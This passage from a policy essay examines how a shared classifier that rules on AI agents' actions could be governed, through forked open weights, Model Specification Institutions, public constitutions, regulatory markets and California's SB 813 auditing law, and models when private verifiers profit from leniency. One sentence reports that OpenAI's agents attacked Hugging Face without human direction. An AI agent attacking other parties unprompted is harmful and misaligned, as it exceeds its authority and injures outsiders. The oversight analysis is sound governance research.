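The damage depends on how far the forks disagree. Suppose five forks each serve a fifth of all shops, and a penalty works only if at least 60% of shops refuse. When an action is plainly forbidden, all five forks classify it as forbidden and the penalty works. In a disputed case, the penalty works if at least three forks classify the action as forbidden, like a majority decision by a panel of five judges. This is acceptable to an operator that can predict the majority.

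A shop can't easily rely on the majority verdict, because it has to know what the other forks decided before it refuses. With open weights, it can run all five forks itself and refuse only when at least three forbid the action. If every shop did this, the majority verdict would become the single shared answer. But if a sixth fork appeared, perhaps made by an operator who wants lenient verdicts, someone would have to decide whether it counts. Whoever keeps the list of recognised forks would have much the same power as Cloudflare has over its directory of bots.

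More simply, a community could agree on one published version and keep the right to leave. The version would have to include the rule text, the weights and the settings. Two companies could then compare digital fingerprints of their files to confirm that the files are identical, without trusting each other's servers. To get matching results, they would also need to fix the random choices a model makes as it writes its reasoning, and even then different hardware might occasionally change the outcome in a close case. The policy files in ROOST's community could become the rule text, though nobody has yet turned them into a version that banks and shops treat as shared.

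The right to leave matters even if nobody uses it. A group still has to move together, as with the shops and the rival list. But those who leave keep a working classifier, and the old owner can't cut them off or delete their past verdicts. A few large platforms could therefore credibly threaten to leave, and a steward who wanted to keep them would listen to them.

That protection mostly serves users large enough to get others to switch with them. A supplier that has lost its orders because of a verdict can't solve the problem by forking the classifier, since the retailers choose which version to consult. But open weights let the supplier run the same query on its own copy, vary the facts, and show the retailer or a court which words led to the verdict. With a private classifier, it would have to ask the owner to run these tests.

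### Who pays for upkeep

A published version needs somebody to maintain it because people find new tricks, laws change and better models appear, as Iris did 13 months after gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI gave the weights away but doesn't help people who run their own copies, and refers them to community pages instead.

Running the model also costs money. For some of its own launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. Each bank or shop would have to cover the cost of running the model itself or pay a host. If most of them chose the same host, that company would control the logs and the updates, although its customers could still take the weights and run them elsewhere.

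Upkeep also has a free-rider problem. WIPO had the same problem with domain-name case law but was large enough to bear it. Wikimedia handles it with donations and volunteers who care about the articles, but people seem unlikely to volunteer to label disputed purchase orders.

Companies and philanthropies have funded ROOST so far. In *Google, OpenAI, Roblox, and Discord Form Child Safety Group*, McKay puts the initial funding at $27 million for the first four years, or nearly $7 million a year until early 2029. That pays for a capable small team, though ROOST has many other tools to build. The funders include Google and OpenAI, which sell AI agents and would therefore be helping to pay for the body that maintains a shared classifier. They couldn't withdraw a version that people had already downloaded, but they could stop funding the next one, and users would then have to find the money or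 keep using a classifier that was slowly going out of date.

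## Proposals for public control: specification bodies and licensed verifiers

Voters can't remove the companies and philanthropies that fund ROOST, but two groups of proposals would give the public some authority over a classifier without requiring the government to own it. In one, a public body writes the rules and decides doubtful cases, while companies may still build the models. In the other, a government sets the results it wants and licenses private firms to make sure AI companies achieve them.

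### Model Specification Institutions

A Model Specification Institution (MSI) is a proposed standing body that would decide how AI agents should behave in one trade or community. Depending on the subject, an MSI could convene a citizens' assembly, a panel of experts, an online jury or an oversight board. A democratic procedure would set the rules for selecting members, much as the law determines how courts pick jurors. AI developers would not choose the members.

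The members would write and revise the MSI's rules in a specification document. The MSI would then produce an official set of examples showing which actions comply with the document. It would also supply a reward model, which scores an agent's behaviour during training by how well it fits the document. Developers could use both to train their agents.

The examples would work much like precedents. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that a legal rule gets its full meaning as judges apply it to varied cases and resolve its ambiguities, and that AI models draw on patterns in their training data in a similar way.

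The last part of the design is a service that agents can query while they work, which would make it a public classifier. When the document doesn't settle a case, the service could refer it immediately to a human jury or return a prediction of what such a jury would decide. Human juries would regularly hear real cases to keep the predictions close to human judgement.

### One supplier, two institutions

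Suppose the local official asks the retailer's agent to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. A retailers' trade association could run an MSI whose document commits members' agents to resist political pressure when they choose suppliers. That general wording is probably enough to forbid dropping the supplier, so no jury would be needed. But the verdict would apply only to retailers that have joined. A retailer that needs planning permission from the official could resign, and it would lose only its membership unless other firms refused to deal with it.

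A state's MSI would start from the law and might reach the opposite answer. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. That rule restrains the official, but the retailer is much freer because a private buyer can usually drop a supplier for any reason that a contract or a specific law doesn't forbid. The state would need a new law to forbid agents from giving in to the official.

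| | Trade association's MSI | State's MSI |
|---|---|---|
| Likely verdict on dropping the supplier | Forbidden, under the members' own rule | Permitted, unless a law forbids agents to give in to such pressure |
| Who has to follow it | Members, who can resign | Every retailer the law covers |
| Cost of ignoring a "forbidden" verdict | Loss of membership, and perhaps of trading partners | A fine or another legal penalty |
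| The supplier's say | None, unless the association gives suppliers seats | A vote, and perhaps a challenge in court |
| Who might bend the rules | Large retailers that pay most of the dues | The party in power, which may be the official's own |

If the official alleged unfair labour practices instead, the state's service would have a practical advantage because it could check whether a court had ruled against the supplier, while the association's MSI might have to ask a jury.

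Neither verdict has much effect if trading partners can't tell whose agent they are dealing with. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an identifier like a car's number plate, which would mean little on its own but which a registry could trace to a legally responsible person or company. They also point out that agents can be copied, split and merged, so a registry would have to track an agent's descendants. Otherwise an operator could escape a bad record by starting a fresh copy.

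### Funding, training and the jury predictor

The proposal doesn't settle who would pay for an MSI. An association funded by dues would find it hard to offend its largest members, and a state body depends on the politicians who set its budget. Charging agents' operators for each query would give the MSI its own income, but also a reason to please its heaviest users.

It is also unclear who would train the model behind the live service. Models can interpret the same rule very differently, as He and colleagues found with Anthropic's constitution, so a developer that supplied the model would still influence the verdicts. An MSI could limit that influence by keeping some jury-decided cases secret and testing every new version of the model on them.

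Institutions could also contradict each other. A retailer might belong to an association whose MSI forbids dropping a supplier when the state's MSI permits it, and a suppliers' association could set up a third MSI. The retailer can obey both of the first two by keeping the supplier, but it couldn't obey both if one required an action that the other forbade. Hadfield and Weingast's theory requires a single answer. Courts have rules about whose law governs a cross-border dispute, and MSIs would need something similar.

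Control of the jury predictor is probably the most serious gap. If 60% of a community would forbid an action and 40% would allow it, a randomly chosen jury of 11, deciding by majority, would forbid it about 75% of the time. A predictor that always returns the most likely verdict would forbid it every time. That consistency helps anyone who has to plan, but the 40% would never win a case. If support for forbidding the action fell from 60% to 51%, the verdicts wouldn't change.

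Whoever runs the predictor may also decide which cases reach real jurors. If the service receives a million queries a day and juries can hear 100, the predictor decides 99.99% of them. Sending jurors only the cases where the predictor is least certain would miss those where it is confident and wrong, so some of the 100 should be drawn at random. Outsiders could then compare the jurors' decisions with the predictor's if the MSI publishes both.

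### Abiri's public constitution

In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri starts from Anthropic's method of training a model to judge its own answers against written principles. Abiri credits the method with making a model's values easier to inspect, but finds two legitimacy deficits in it.

A model that follows a company's document raises two problems. The first is opacity, because people can read the document's principles and still not know how the model got from them to a particular decision. The second is the lack of a shared political community. A public authority's decisions draw on norms and a history that it shares with the people affected, but the model has no such connection to them, however sensible the document is.

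Abiri proposes that the public deliberate on and write an AI constitution. "AI courts" would decide concrete cases under it, and developers would use the resulting case law in training. The constitution and case law resemble an MSI's document and examples, but their authority would come from a whole political community rather than a trade or a voluntary group.

The proposal deals better with the second deficit than with the first. A court's written reasons would explain its own decisions, but a model trained on them would still decide millions of other cases without a reliable explanation. The courts would at least keep some of the interpretation in public hands. The harder problem is that developers sell the same model in many countries. If each country wrote its own constitution, developers would need either a separate version of the model for each country or some way of choosing between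 the constitutions.

### Two trials of public input

Developers have already asked the public for principles, on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran a trial called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half.

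Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The public's model showed less bias across nine social categories and did about as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics.

However, Anthropic and its partner decided which statements to remove as irrelevant or duplicate and how to turn the rest into principles. The model was an experiment, and Anthropic didn't adopt the public's constitution for its products, though it later added one principle from the trial, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

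In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible answers to difficult questions. It then checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some disagreements, which it chose itself.

The main weakness of these trials is that the company chose the participants and the questions, and could ignore the answers. Sample size is a smaller problem, because a truly random sample of 1,000 people measures opinion to within about three percentage points, although people recruited online are not a random sample. An MSI is meant to fix the main weakness by having a public procedure select the members. But even a well-chosen assembly could only advise unless a law or contract made the developer follow its document.

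### Regulatory markets

Governments often lack the technical knowledge to check what AI companies do, and neither MSIs nor a public constitution solves that problem. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, designed regulatory markets to deal with it. They fault current practice because companies and industry-led standards bodies decide how much risk is acceptable with little public input, and because nobody yet has reliable methods for measuring that risk.

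In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes that AI companies must meet. It might require self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers, or hiring software not to produce the kind of unequal results that US employment law forbids. It licenses several private regulators, which compete for AI companies as customers. Each regulator decides what its customers must do to meet the outcomes and checks that they do it. The government treats a company as in good standing if any licensed regulator does, and penalizes companies that hire none.

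Competition is supposed to attract investment in better and cheaper ways of testing AI. It also makes the government's threat to revoke a regulator's licence believable, since customers can move to another regulator. FINRA also regulates under government supervision, but it has no competitors, and the SEC approves its rules instead of measuring its results.

The design conflicts with Hadfield's earlier theory when it is applied to a public classifier. Competing regulators can safely use different methods to test a car's brakes. But if they gave different verdicts on whether an agent may drop a supplier, a bank wouldn't know which verdict to follow. The government could order everyone to honour a "permitted" verdict from any licensed regulator, but operators would then look for the regulator that permits the most. It might be better to have a single rule text and a shared appeals body, and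 let the regulators compete on speed, price and accuracy.

### California's SB 813

California's Senate Bill 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, began as something close to a regulatory market. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which the state's Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI systems under plans that the organizations wrote themselves. The Attorney General could reject a plan but not modify it. If a certified system injured someone, certification would be a defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

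Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of these private regulators and thought only a handful of bodies were qualified. Each regulator would also audit its own independence from the industry. The Judiciary Committee pointed out that immunity weakens the incentive to be careful and leaves injured people to bear the loss. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree, both opposed the bill.

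The legislature then rewrote the bill several times. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version with a new state commission. By then the private bodies were called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

| Version | Who would set the standards | What certification or an audit would do in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private regulators, in plans the Attorney General could not modify | Provide a defence against injury and damage claims |
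| May 2025 | Private regulators | Create a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut |
| July 2026 | A seven-member state commission | Count as relevant evidence |
| September 2026 (enacted) | No new commission; a state agency sets criteria for IVOs, which propose their own methods | Count as relevant evidence |

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records the May change. In October 2025, Fathom was still describing a bargain in which companies would volunteer for certification in exchange for some legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the July version and records the Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The Chamber also feared that the commission's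 standards would work as regulations without the usual public notice and court review. This second objection was a good one, because people would have had trouble challenging rules that were officially voluntary.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. No company has to hire an IVO. The agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but the agency only has to consult consumer and labour groups "as appropriate".

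Newsom also signed a companion law, AB 1405. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and that from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit.

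OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that they would add to a patchwork of rules. For now, the laws do more to create an auditing profession than to establish public control. The audits they define examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could check how a company runs its classifier but would not rule on whether an agent may drop a supplier.

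The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Illinois now requires the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year, and that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors. In June 2026, two members of Congress published a draft federal bill that would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) twice a year. An analyst quoted by MLex (2026) expects AI audits to become prominent in 2027.

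### Shopping for the mildest verifier

The main objection to private verifiers is that companies will choose whichever is easiest to satisfy, as complainants can in domain-name disputes and bond issuers can with rating agencies. The findings in the 2025 version of SB 813, reproduced by LegiPlex, predicted instead that private regulators would create "a race to the top for transparency and safety". That could happen if customers or insurers rewarded companies for choosing a strict verifier, but rating agencies could also have competed on strictness, and they still gave triple-A grades to bad mortgage securities.

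The enacted law lets a company pay its own verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This addresses only the crudest form of the problem, since the company can still hire a different verifier the next year. A company that expects a bad report from every verifier can also hire none, just as developers could keep their AILuminate grades unpublished.

Verifiers can also depend on a company for free access to its models. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction, and METR investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR may have been entirely fair, but few nonprofits could have paid for that access themselves. Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether an IVO has any "operational"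 dependence on the company it assesses, and an arrangement like this might count. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would help reduce this dependence.

Hadfield accepts that private regulators will want to please their customers, and considers this partly useful because it encourages them to keep costs down. Hadfield argues that there is a limit to how lenient they can be, because the government can withdraw a regulator's licence if it finds that the regulator has missed its required outcomes, which reduces the regulator's market share to zero. Competitors also have a reason to report a rival that misleads the government. Hadfield claims only that capture is probably no more likely than with a public regulator.

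California's enacted law leaves out much of what this reply relies on. Under the March 2025 version, the Attorney General could revoke a regulator's status if a system it had certified caused significant harm. The final law's grounds for suspension include incompetence, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity, but not the results of the systems an IVO has assessed. The agency has until 2028 to decide whether to suspend IVOs over such results. It could perhaps treat a run of bad outcomes as evidence of incompetence. It could also add a ground of its own, since nothing in the text limits it to those listed.

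### What the regulator would have to measure

The threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if the regulator has enough information to detect it. Suppose a verifier can earn an extra $10 million a year by being lenient, and its licence is worth $50 million in future profits. Leniency then loses money only if it raises the yearly chance of losing the licence by more than 20 percentage points.

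Suppose also that a careful verifier's approvals lead to one serious harm per 100,000 agent actions, and a lenient verifier's lead to two. The regulator withdraws a licence when the number of harms reaches a level that a careful verifier would have at most a 5% chance of reaching.

| Actions the regulator can follow up | Harms needed to withdraw a licence | Chance a careful verifier loses it | Chance a lenient verifier loses it |
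|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | 5% | 84% |

With 100,000 actions, leniency adds only about 12 percentage points to the risk, so it is still worthwhile for the verifier. With a million, it adds about 79 points and is no longer worthwhile. But if the regulator is reluctant to close a verifier and acts on only one in five such findings, the extra risk falls to about 16 points and leniency is worthwhile again. Regulators are often reluctant to close a firm, particularly when a market has only two or three. The government would have to make sure that a failed verifier's customers could switch to another verifier quickly, which is why Hadfield wants rules that let customers take their data when they leave.

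Counts of harm would have to come from somebody other than the verifier or its customers. Banks, courts and injured people could report harms, using agent identifiers to link each one to the approval that preceded it. Hadfield and colleagues also propose "model deployment cards", regular reports by developers on how their models behave in use. These would help, but developers would be reporting on themselves.

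The regulator would also have to count lawful actions that a verifier had wrongly forbidden, or a verifier could get a perfect record by forbidding nearly everything. These errors are harder to find because the forbidden action never takes place. The regulator could draw verdicts at random from the logs and have a jury or an expert panel decide the same cases without seeing the original verdicts.

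Raw totals would still be unfair to some verifiers. A verifier that checks agents handling large payments will probably see more serious harm than one that checks restaurant bookings, even if the first is stricter. To distinguish lenient verifiers from those with riskier customers, the regulator could send every verifier the same disguised test cases. It should also record which customers switch after an unfavourable verdict and where they go, and look more closely at any verifier that keeps attracting them.

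These methods suit harms that are fairly common and that somebody notices, such as car accidents or mistaken payments. They are much less useful for one of Hadfield's examples, a rule that an AI model must not make it easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon. With luck there will be no attacks, whether verifiers are careful or careless, and a regulator that waits for a difference in outcomes may see one only after an attack. It would have to judge the verifiers' tests directly. Hadfield expects the government to need some technical staff in any case, but judging those tests takes much of the expertise that regulatory markets were designed to let governments do without.
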